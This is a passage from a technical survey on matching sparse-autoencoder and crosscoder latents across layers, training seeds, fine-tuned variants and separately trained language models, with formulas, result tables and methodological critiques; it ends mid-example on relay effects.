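Each $w_r$ is a direction in activation space, $V_{\ell r}$ is how strongly it appears at layer ℓ, and $U_{ir}$ is how much latent *i* uses it. All latents share the layer patterns *V*, so updating one latent's weights affects several layers together. The main experiments use a more flexible version, the tensor ring, which replaces these numbers with small matrices and lets a layer pattern act differently for different latents. Each fmxcoder is sized to have as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

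Layer masking sets each layer's input to zero with probability 0.05, independently for each token, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. A latent that reads only the masked layer fails on those tokens, so training favors latents that can read several layers.

On Pythia-410M, factorization alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding masking roughly doubled it. The table shows how well the best single latent separated the classes in a labeled dataset, as an F1 score averaged over six classification tasks.

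| Model | Separate SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorization greatly improved the scores, but masking then lowered them by 5 to 9 points, so the improvement doesn't come from latents that depend on more layers. Greater dependence on several layers lowers scores in this test, perhaps because some useful features belong to one layer.

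Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to sort latents into those that detect concepts and those that detect surface patterns, such as digits or punctuation. The full fmxcoders had between 1,195 and 3,319 concept latents per model, compared with 128 to 405 for standard crosscoders. In the Gemma fmxcoder, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0 despite a norm coherence of 5.8. The counts cover only the full fmxcoder and the standard crosscoder, so they can't separate the effect of masking from that of factorization. Part of the rise in functional coherence is also expected from the training method, since masking trains the dictionary on inputs with zeroed layers and functional coherence measures its response to them. Each result comes from a single training run.

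### Choosing one layer for each token

Routed dictionaries also use one set of encoder and decoder directions for many layers, but they encode only one layer's vector for each token. In RouteSAE, the design that Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, a small router makes the choice. It adds up the vectors from the candidate layers, applies a learned matrix *W*, and converts the results into probabilities:

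$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{\ell} x^{\ell}\Big), \qquad \ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\, p_{\ell} .$$

The dictionary then encodes and reconstructs $p_{\ell^*} x^{\ell^*}$. The factor $p_{\ell^*}$ lets gradients reach the router, so the two train together.

Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active latents per token, it produced 22.5 percent more interpretable features than their baseline SAEs. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced more than RouteSAE did, though the number of interpretable features fell faster as they allowed more active latents. Some of the gain may therefore come from using a wider mix of layers rather than from how the router chooses among them.

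ScopeSAE, from Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, chooses the layer that matters most for the model's next prediction. If *J* is the log-probability of the next token, the score of layer ℓ is

$$s_{\ell} = \nabla_{x^{\ell}} J \cdot x^{\ell} ,$$

a linear estimate of how much *J* would fall if the whole vector at that layer were zero. Zeng and colleagues standardize the scores across layers before picking the highest, to keep differences in gradient size between depths from biasing the choice. But this can't change the choice for any token, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides them all by the same positive number. Any such bias therefore remains.

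In both designs, index *i* refers to the same pair of directions whichever layer the method selects. Neither design can show by itself that a feature persists across layers, because each reads only the selected layer for a given token. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 ScopeSAE features and found that 87 percent drew all their selected vectors from a single layer, and 95 percent drew at least 80 percent from one layer. They conclude that most features refer to the layer that usually supplies their vectors, and stress that they observed this pattern and did not design it in.

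This concentration is weaker evidence about the latents if the method selects layers unevenly. If it sent nearly every token to layer 9, almost every latent would look like a layer-9 latent, even those that would respond the same way at other layers. In Zeng and colleagues' own run of RouteSAE, the router chose the same layer 99.4 percent of the time. They attribute this to training the router to make reconstruction easy.

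That run may not be typical of RouteSAE. It produced 2,784 interpretable features, slightly fewer than the 2,916 from an ordinary TopK SAE, whereas Shi and colleagues reported over 4,000 for RouteSAE and over 3,000 for TopK. The two groups used the same language model, range of layers and activation threshold, so the difference probably comes from training or from the details of how they counted features.

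### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Instead of sharing latents, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary at each layer and train its latents to predict those of the next. Let $h^{t}$ be the residual stream entering layer *t*. The dictionary at that layer encodes $h^{t}$, but its decoder predicts the stream one layer later:

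$$z^{t} = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}^{t} h^{t} + b_{\text{enc}}^{t}), \qquad \hat{h}^{t+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{t} z^{t} + b_{\text{dec}}^{t} .$$

In the first of two training phases, each dictionary keeps 64 latents active and learns to make $\hat{h}^{t+1}$ close to the true $h^{t+1}$. The last dictionary has no next layer, so it learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backward from the last layer. Once the dictionary at layer *t* + 1 is finished, its weights stay fixed, and its encoder turns both the predicted and the true stream into latent activations:

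$$\hat{z}^{t+1} = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}^{t+1} \hat{h}^{t+1} + b_{\text{enc}}^{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{t} = \lVert \hat{z}^{t+1} - z^{t+1} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The dictionary at layer *t* thus learns to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly.

Kaneko and colleagues describe the links between neighboring dictionaries with the matrix

$$M^{t} = W_{\text{enc}}^{t+1}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{t}, \qquad M_{ji}^{t} = e_j^{t+1} \cdot d_i^{t} .$$

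The entry $M_{ji}^{t}$ is how much one unit of latent *i* adds to the input of latent *j* at the next layer, ignoring the offsets and the TopK rule. For each latent *i*, the top-5 ratio is the share of its total absolute coupling that goes to its five most strongly coupled latents. If the absolute couplings were 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio would be 9/10.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 small. $R^2$ measures how well a linear regression predicts the next layer's pre-activations on held-out text. Output KL measures how much the model's predictions change when a reconstruction replaces the true vector.

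| Design | Top-5 ratio | $R^2$ | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse-to-sparse | 0.495 | 0.543 | 0.056 |
| crosscoder | 0.345 | 0.394 | 0.066 |
| separate TopK SAEs | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.087 |
| shared encoder | 0.185 | 0.270 | 0.102 |

Kaneko and colleagues caution that these correspondence measures overlap with the training objective, which directly rewards predicting the next layer's latents. They use the measures to check that training had its intended effect, not as independent evidence of interpretability. The comparison also favors sparse-to-sparse learning because its decoder already predicts the next layer's stream, whereas an ordinary SAE's decoder describes its own layer and doesn't include the effects of the sublayers in between.

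One of their controls shows that a high top-5 ratio doesn't guarantee a high $R^2$. They trained an unrestricted matrix to map one layer's latents directly to the next layer's, without passing through the residual stream. Averaged over eight models, its top-5 ratio was 0.766, compared with 0.537 for sparse-to-sparse learning. But its $R^2$ was only 0.309, below both the 0.587 for sparse-to-sparse learning and the 0.323 they got by assuming that the stream doesn't change.

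Ratios of 0.2 to 0.5 are also surprisingly high for dictionaries with 12,288 latents per layer. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. If all directions had length 1, a latent's couplings to thousands of unrelated latents would add up to about 350, and five perfect matches would account for under 2 percent of the total. The high ratios suggest that the encoder directions differ greatly in length, since training fixes only the decoder directions at length 1. A few latents with very long encoder directions could dominate the couplings of many upstream latents, which would raise the ratio without any specific correspondence.

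Comparing the meanings of linked latents makes it less likely that this explains everything. Kaneko and colleagues paired each of 50 latents in GPT-2 Large with its most strongly coupled latent at the next layer. One language model described the latents, and another compared the descriptions. The second model classified 72 percent of the pairs as expressing the same concept, compared with 2 percent of random pairs and 48 percent of pairs from an SAE trained to preserve GPT-2 Large's output.

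In sparse-to-sparse learning, a feature can have different indices at different layers. In GPT-2 Large, following the strongest coupling at each step leads from latent 18,342 at layer 14, which responds to praise such as "excellent performance", to latent 6,118 at layer 17. Other chains split or merge, so the design doesn't force a one-to-one correspondence. It also doesn't prove that one latent causes the next. Kaneko and colleagues found that ablating the most active latents had large effects on the model's output, but this tests the importance of those latents, not the links between them.

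### Imposing an index with a shared encoder

The shared encoder in the table above is a control that tests whether making layers use the same index is enough to make them correspond. Each layer has its own decoder, but all layers use the same encoder directions, so latent *i* detects the same direction at every layer.

This design had the lowest top-5 ratio of the methods Kaneko and colleagues compared, in all eight language models. It also had the lowest $R^2$ and the highest output KL, so the questionable top-5 ratio isn't the only evidence that it performed poorly. On GPT-2 small, separately trained TopK SAEs did better on all three measures, even though their indices are unrelated across layers. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a single encoder has to compromise between layers and so fits none of them well.

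Giving latents the same index across layers therefore doesn't make them correspond. These results don't show that sharing weights always fails, however. The multi-layer SAE shares the decoder as well as the encoder across layers, and Lawson and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations about as well as single-layer SAEs. But even in that model, sharing an index did not keep a latent active from layer to layer.

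### Training only on what earlier layers do not predict

ReSAE, short for residualized sparse autoencoder, takes the opposite approach. Much of the residual stream at a later layer is information carried forward from earlier ones, so separate dictionaries learn the same content repeatedly. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this content before training the later dictionary. For an earlier layer A and a later layer B, they fit a linear prediction with an offset and keep the remainder:

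$$x^{B} \approx G x^{A} + g, \qquad u^{B} = x^{B} - (G x^{A} + g) .$$

They train an ordinary SAE at layer A and another on the remainder $u^{B}$. To reconstruct layer B, they combine the two:

$$\hat{x}^{B} = G \hat{x}^{A} + g + \hat{u}^{B} .$$

A latent that writes $d_i$ at layer A contributes $G d_i$ at layer B, which is a direction rather than a latent in layer B's dictionary. Indices in the two dictionaries don't correspond, and a latent at B represents something that a linear prediction from A misses.

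On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs' decoder directions were less redundant than those of ordinary SAEs, but ReSAEs explained less of the variance in the activations. Poduval and colleagues then replaced the activations at several layers at once with their reconstructions. Errors at one layer change the input to the next dictionary, but a ReSAE subtracts the predictable part of that change before encoding. On Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents could be active.

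ReSAEs also did better when a classifier predicted a label from a few latents. They usually did worse at removing a misleading association without harming the useful signal, so ordinary SAEs may be preferable for some ablation experiments.

A feature at layer B can be linearly predictable from layer A even if it was first written between the two layers. Suppose an MLP between A and B writes a "Paris" direction in proportion to an "Eiffel Tower" direction at A. The matrix *G* learns this relationship and removes the "Paris" direction from $u^{B}$, so layer B's dictionary needs no latent for "Paris" in these contexts. Conversely, a feature that passes through a nonlinear change can stay in the remainder and look new.

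Poduval and colleagues suggest that *G* also shows how a linear intervention at one layer will appear at the next. But *G* comes from correlations in unaltered runs, so it can mispredict the effects of interventions. If two features at A always occur together with equal strength and only one of them drives a feature at B, the fit attributes half the effect to each. It then predicts that ablating either one will halve the feature at B. In fact, ablating the one that drives it removes the feature at B completely, and ablating the other does nothing.

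## Matching across training runs and model variants

Researchers also match latents between dictionaries from different training runs or for different language models. The available methods depend on what the two dictionaries have in common.

| The two dictionaries describe... | Activations | Coordinates | Usable comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer of one model, with different random seeds | identical | identical | decoder cosine, co-activation, effects of ablation |
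| a model and its fine-tuned variant | different, often similar | inherited | one dictionary for both models, co-activation, decoder cosine with some caution |
| two separately trained models | different | unrelated | co-activation on the same text, decoder cosine after fitting a map |

Fine-tuning leaves the coordinates of the residual stream in place, so the cosine similarity between decoder vectors from a parent model and its descendant is meaningful, although a feature's direction may have moved during fine-tuning. Between separately trained models, raw cosine similarity is not meaningful, even if the vectors have the same number of dimensions. Matching features by co-activation avoids this problem, but both models must split the text into the same tokens.

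### Dictionaries from different seeds

When two dictionaries describe identical activations, any disagreement between them must come from SAE training. Such disagreement is common. Paulo and Belrose found a match rate of only about 30 percent for large dictionaries, as cited in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026).

Venhoff and colleagues ran a similar test on a dictionary with just 15 latents for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained to reason step by step. They trained the dictionary from five seeds and matched the latents one to one between each of the ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 matched pairs (93.3 percent) had a cosine similarity above 0.7. But this dictionary describes activations averaged over whole sentences, and it can capture only the broadest differences between them. Its stability is therefore weak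 evidence that dictionaries with thousands of latents would be stable too.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures stability one latent at a time. Its main experiment used 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for layer 7 of GPT-2, which differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, the experimenters counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If $X_i$ is this count, the latent's reappearance rate is

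$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95} .$$

The average rate was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The paper calls a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05.

This average doesn't contradict the figure of 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose studied larger dictionaries and also checked whether the encoder and decoder directions led to the same match, which is a stricter test than a decoder cosine alone. The type of SAE matters too, as these results for GPT-2 show:

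| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Small differences between designs deserve little weight, since the same paper elsewhere gives different figures for TopK dictionaries of the same size at the same layer (8.0 percent unstable and 44.7 percent stable). Dictionary size also had inconsistent effects. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 21.9 to 8.8 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2 to 46.8 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

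More training data makes latents more reproducible, up to a point. On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2 percent of latents had a strict match in the reference, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with these smaller amounts of data, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately before its individual latents are reproducible.

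The same paper proves that two runs will converge on the same latents as data increases, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. The second condition is doubtful. If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more data can't determine which one training finds.

### What becomes of unstable latents

The GPT-2 results suggest that different seeds often divide up the same content in different ways. The unstable latents of one dictionary spanned largely the same space as those of another, even though their individual directions rarely matched.

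They reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, generated from 100 known features, 80 of which pointed in general directions while the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run covered the plane with different directions, like the two sets of three latents on a circle. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it accounts for all unstable latents in a real model.

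Unstable latents also matter less to the model individually. On GPT-2 they fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. To compensate for this difference, the experimenters removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for stable latents, which suggests that many unstable latents respond to fragments of words.

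A latent can have a plausible description without being reproducible. In dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, some latents still received descriptions that predicted their activations well, but very few latents were stable.

### Seed agreement as the reference level for cross-layer matches

The reference level for a match rate between layers is the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. Suppose that 30 percent of the latents at layer A have a match at layer B. If only 30 percent would have a match in a second dictionary for layer A, this is the result one would expect if every feature persisted unchanged, so the features behind the other 70 percent need not have disappeared or changed.

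Let $p_i$ be the probability that a new dictionary for the same layer contains a match for latent *i*. If every feature persisted and the dictionary at layer B were just as reproducible, the expected match rate between layers would be the average of $p_i$. That average was 0.75 for GPT-2, so we would expect a quarter of the latents to lack a match even if nothing changed between the layers.

The null baseline described earlier gives the corresponding lower level, the match rate expected for unrelated latents. Let *m* be the observed rate, $m_0$ the null rate and *s* the rate between seeds. A rough way to place *m* between the two levels is

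$$\frac{m - m_0}{s - m_0} .$$

If *m* = 0.50, $m_0$ = 0.05 and *s* = 0.75, the result is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. All three rates have to be measured with the same matching rule, threshold, dictionary size and sparsity. Dictionaries for two layers can agree more than two independent runs would if they share starting weights or training text, so the seed rate is not a strict upper limit.

The reference level can change with depth. In GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the unstable share was 21.9 percent at layer 4, 8.0 percent at layer 7 and 3.1 percent at layer 10. A match rate that rises with depth could therefore partly reflect more reproducible dictionaries rather than more persistent features. In Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share was only 4.2 percent at layer 7 and fell to 0.5 percent at layer 18. Instability can therefore explain less of the greater persistence that SAE Match found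 in that model's later layers, although SAE Match used different dictionaries.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also reports that stable latents in GPT-2 are much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. An unstable latent's lack of a match at the next layer is weak evidence that a feature has disappeared, since the latent would probably have had no match in another training run at its own layer either. Reporting persistence separately for stable latents is more informative. The two tests aren't fully independent, though. Both use the best decoder cosine among thousands of candidates, so a latent in a crowded part of the space is more likely to have a match in either test.

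### Ablating a match in place of the original

A high cosine between seeds still doesn't guarantee that two latents are interchangeable in an experiment. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that encode images. The experimenter ablates latent *i* from one dictionary, separately ablates its match *j* from another, and records the changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ in the encoder's final output. The output error is

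$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_j - \delta_i \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2} ,$$

with both sums taken over the same held-out images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, if the second ablation changes the output in the same direction as the first but only half as much, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

The table counts a pair as high-cosine if its decoder cosine and encoder cosine are both above 0.7.

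| Encoder and layer | Matched pairs that pass | High-cosine pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

Every pair that passed was a high-cosine pair, but 11 to 41 percent of high-cosine pairs failed. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions. The low rate at DINOv2's layer 6 may be due to the dictionary rather than the depth, since about 552 latents were active per token there, compared with 76 in the smaller dictionary at layer 11.

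Some of the failures follow from arithmetic. One can compute the same kind of error at the layer of the ablation by comparing what the two latents write, $z_i d_i$ and $z_j d_j$. Let *c* be their decoder cosine, ρ their co-activation, and *r* the overall size of latent *j*'s activations relative to latent *i*'s. Expanding the square gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Two latents with *c* = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and equally large activations have an error of 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. The most favorable *r* lowers the error only to $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair needs *c*ρ of at least 0.87 to pass. A decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold in studies that compare training seeds, gives an error of at least 0.51 even if the two latents always fire together.

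The later layers can change the outcome, but they seldom did in these experiments. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one pair, the layer error was 0.178 and the output error was 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on new images. The layer error takes less compute than the output test, so a researcher could use it to screen matches and run the output test only on the most important ones.

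Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures either. Replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second dictionary raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2's layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the smaller dictionary at layer 11. The experiment used image encoders with dictionaries trained on only 4,000 images, so the rates may not carry over to language models.

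### A model and its fine-tuned variant

Fine-tuning can change when an existing feature is active, change its direction, or create a new feature. Researchers compare a model with its variant in three main ways, which differ in how well they distinguish these changes.

One approach is to train a dictionary on the original model and apply it, with its weights frozen, to both the original and the variant. Latent *i* then has the same encoder and decoder directions in each model, so latents can be matched by index and seed instability can't create differences. However, the dictionary has no latents for features that exist only in the variant, so these features end up in the reconstruction error or in a mixture of existing latents.

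Separate dictionaries can represent what is new in each model, but a latent without a match may be unstable across training runs rather than new. To tell how often this happens, a researcher needs to train a second dictionary on the original model and count the latents that lack a match even without fine-tuning. Starting the variant's dictionary from the trained weights of the original model's dictionary, as Bricken and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem. A crosscoder trains on both models together and gives each latent one decoder direction per model.

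In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested frozen dictionaries on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using web text, and measured the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained. Switching from web text to chat text raised this share by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3 percent. Qwen2.5 showed almost no increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its base training data.

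They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens for which the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9, about 13 to 17 percent of the total. For these tokens they computed two ratios:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|} .$$

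The explained ratio (ER) compares the dictionary's error on the chat model with the difference between the base and chat models. The intersection ratio (IR) measures the overlap between their sets of active latents, $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$. If each model had 100 active latents and they shared 40, IR would be 40/160 = 0.25. ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5.

These results show that a base dictionary captures much of the difference between the models by activating different latents. The chat models could still have new features, since the error is 30 to 70 percent as large as the difference between the models, and SAEs trained on the chat models reconstructed chat activations better. The low overlap is also hard to interpret, because Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the activations differed, and TopK can replace many latents after a modest change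 in the vector. A useful baseline would be how much the active latents overlap for two equally different vectors within one model.

Their case study of refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests, has similar limits. In Gemma 2 2B, they used the frozen dictionary to find the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, first with the chat model's activations and then with the base model's. Only 5 latents appeared in both lists. A combination of the chat model's latents could strongly influence refusal, which supports the claim that latents already in the base dictionary take on a new role. But the combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the direction they were trying to reconstruct, so it missed about three quarters of that direction's squared length.

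Whether fine-tuning reuses the base model's existing mechanisms may also depend on the training method. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with a small set of vectors, each meant to trigger one kind of reasoning step, and used the fine-tuned model to decide when to apply them. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76 percent of the performance gap between the base and fine-tuned models when the latter were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent when they were trained to imitate another model's reasoning. They conclude that imitation installs new mechanisms, but the low recovery could also mean that their method failed to find suitable vectors in the base model.

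### How a crosscoder can make a shared feature look new

Crosscoders seem well suited to finding features that a chat model has and its base model lacks, but a sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model. It can do this by producing a latent whose decoder vector is long in the chat model and has length zero in the base model.

A common penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions in the two models. Like the L1 penalty in an ordinary SAE, it lowers a feature's reconstructed strength by λ/2, and it does this separately in each model. A feature weaker than λ/2 drops to zero. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed at strengths 1.5 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model represents the feature at a fifth of the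 chat model's strength.

The penalty also does not favor one latent shared by both models over a separate latent for each. A shared latent with activation *z* and two decoder directions of length 1 adds 2λ*z* to the loss. Two separate latents add λ*z* each, for the same total. A feature that is equally strong in both models can therefore be split into one latent that seems specific to the base model and another that seems specific to the chat model.

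In *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified both problems and proposed a diagnostic and a repair. The diagnostic, latent scaling, keeps the latent's activations and chat-model direction fixed and fits how much of that direction each model's activations contain. In the example above, the fitted amounts would be 0.4 and 2, showing that the feature is shared. This check could still miss a shared feature whose direction changed during fine-tuning, because it uses the chat model's direction for both models.

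The repair replaces the penalty on size with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Without that penalty, weak decoder directions no longer shrink to zero. BatchTopK also limits how many latents can be active, so training favors one shared latent over two separate ones that would count twice toward the limit. In a comparison of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, this change greatly reduced the number of latents that falsely looked specific to the chat model.

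### Separately trained models and checkpoints

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so a researcher has to learn a map between their activations before comparing directions. This is known as model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit one linear map with an offset from a small model to a larger one in the same family, and another in the opposite direction:

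$$x_{\text{large}} \approx P_{\uparrow}\, x_{\text{small}} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad x_{\text{small}} \approx P_{\downarrow}\, x_{\text{large}} + b_{\downarrow} .$$

They can then move a whole dictionary to the larger model. Its latents read the larger model's activations through the downward map and write through the upward map, so

$$e_i' = P_{\downarrow}^{\top} e_i, \qquad d_i' = P_{\uparrow}\, d_i .$$

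Latent *i* of the larger model's dictionary comes directly from latent *i* of the smaller model's, but this doesn't guarantee that the larger model uses the same feature. The transferred dictionary performs worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can represent only as many dimensions as the smaller model has (2,304 of 3,584 for Gemma 2 2B and 9B). Still, using it as the starting point for further training saved 30 to 50 percent of the computation in the Pythia experiments.

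One way to test a map is to run the first layers of one model, use the map to convert the activations, and finish with the last layers of the other model. The resulting loss was 11 percent higher than GPT-2 medium's own when mapping from GPT-2 small, and 39 percent higher than Gemma 2 9B's own when mapping from Gemma 2 2B. A map that does well on average can still fail for individual features. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a chosen language, and the vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

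If the two models also use different tokenizers, even co-activation is hard to measure. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares automatic descriptions of latents that respond to a single word, and finds a Gemma counterpart for 24 percent of such latents in GPT-2. Because these descriptions are unreliable, the matches are only candidates, and the 24 percent figure is not an estimate of how many features the models share.

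Checkpoints of one training run are easier to compare because later checkpoints inherit their coordinates from earlier ones. A researcher can apply a frozen dictionary to all of them, continue training a dictionary from one checkpoint to the next, or match separate dictionaries by their activations, as *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* does with rank correlation. Separate dictionaries need a seed baseline at every checkpoint. The GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, and a language model at the start of training is in a similar state. Latents could therefore seem to persist more as training proceeds only because the dictionaries become more reproducible. Matches can also drift over many checkpoints, as they can over many layers, so comparing the first and last checkpoints directly is a useful check.

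### Differences between dictionary families

Dictionaries for the same language model can differ in more than their seed. A dictionary family is a group of SAEs trained with the same recipe, such as Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues examined whether latents for the same word play the same causal role in different families. They selected latents whose decoder direction points clearly toward one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input), then ablated those latents.

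One of their measures uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens rank highest there. They ranked the latent's token before and after the ablation, and counted the latent as recovered if the token's rank number at most doubled. For tokens near the top of the list, the limit was rank 5.

| Language model | Dictionary family | Latents counted as recovered |
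|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 95.5% |

The word "recovered" is misleading here because Cho and colleagues read the stream at the same layer as the ablation, before any later sublayer could compensate. A high score means the stream still favored the token without one latent's contribution. This would happen if the dictionary spread the token's representation over several latents, or if the latent contributed only a little.

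The high scores for Llama Scope can't be attributed to the dictionaries alone, because Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and neither model has results for another dictionary family. The clearest evidence that dictionaries affect the scores comes from Gemma 3 1B, where the scores differ by 22 points even though the activations are the same. In a comparison of 627 token-matched latents across both Gemma models, ablating BatchTopK latents also had a larger effect on later layers than ablating Gemma Scope latents.

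Cho and colleagues tested whether the activation rule was responsible. In a controlled comparison of 142 latents at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, ablation damaged the token's rank more with JumpReLU, the rule Gemma Scope uses, than with TopK. The activation rule could explain the earlier result only if the difference ran the other way, so they suspect other parts of the training recipe. The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak because the effect was small and came from a single layer.

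An ablation removes what a dictionary has assigned to a latent, so its effect depends on the dictionary as well as the language model. If a researcher uses one dictionary family at layer 8 and another at layer 20, a difference in causal role between the layers could come from the dictionaries. Using the same family at both layers reduces this risk, and repeating the ablation with a second family shows whether the result depends on the choice of family.

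## Measuring what an upstream latent does to downstream latents

A good match shows that two latents are similar. To find out whether the earlier one acts on the later one, an experimenter has to change the earlier latent and measure the response. Let latent *i* belong to the dictionary at layer A, and latent *j* to the dictionary at a later layer B. The experimenter sets the activation of latent *i* to a chosen value *v* and runs the later layers on the altered stream. The relay effect (a working term, not a standard one) is the average change in latent *j* over inputs where latent *i* is active:

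$$R_{ij}(v) = E\left[\tilde z_j^{B} - z_j^{B} \;\middle|\; z_i^{A} > 0\right].$$

With *v* = 0, the intervention is an ablation, and a negative relay effect means that latent *i* normally raises latent *j*. If latent *j* averages 3 on inputs where latent *i* is active, and 1 on the same inputs after the ablation, the relay effect is −2. The average includes only these inputs because ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. If latent *i* fires on 0.4 percent of tokens, averaging over all tokens would shrink the effect from −2 to −0.008.

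### Two matching latents with a common cause

Suppose the embedding of the token "court" contains a direction $u_0$. The MLP in layer 3 reads $u_0$ and writes another direction, $u_1$, which latent *i* detects at layer 8. The MLP in layer 12 then cancels the component along $u_1$. The MLP in layer 15 reads $u_0$ and writes $u_1$ again, and latent *j* detects it at layer 20.

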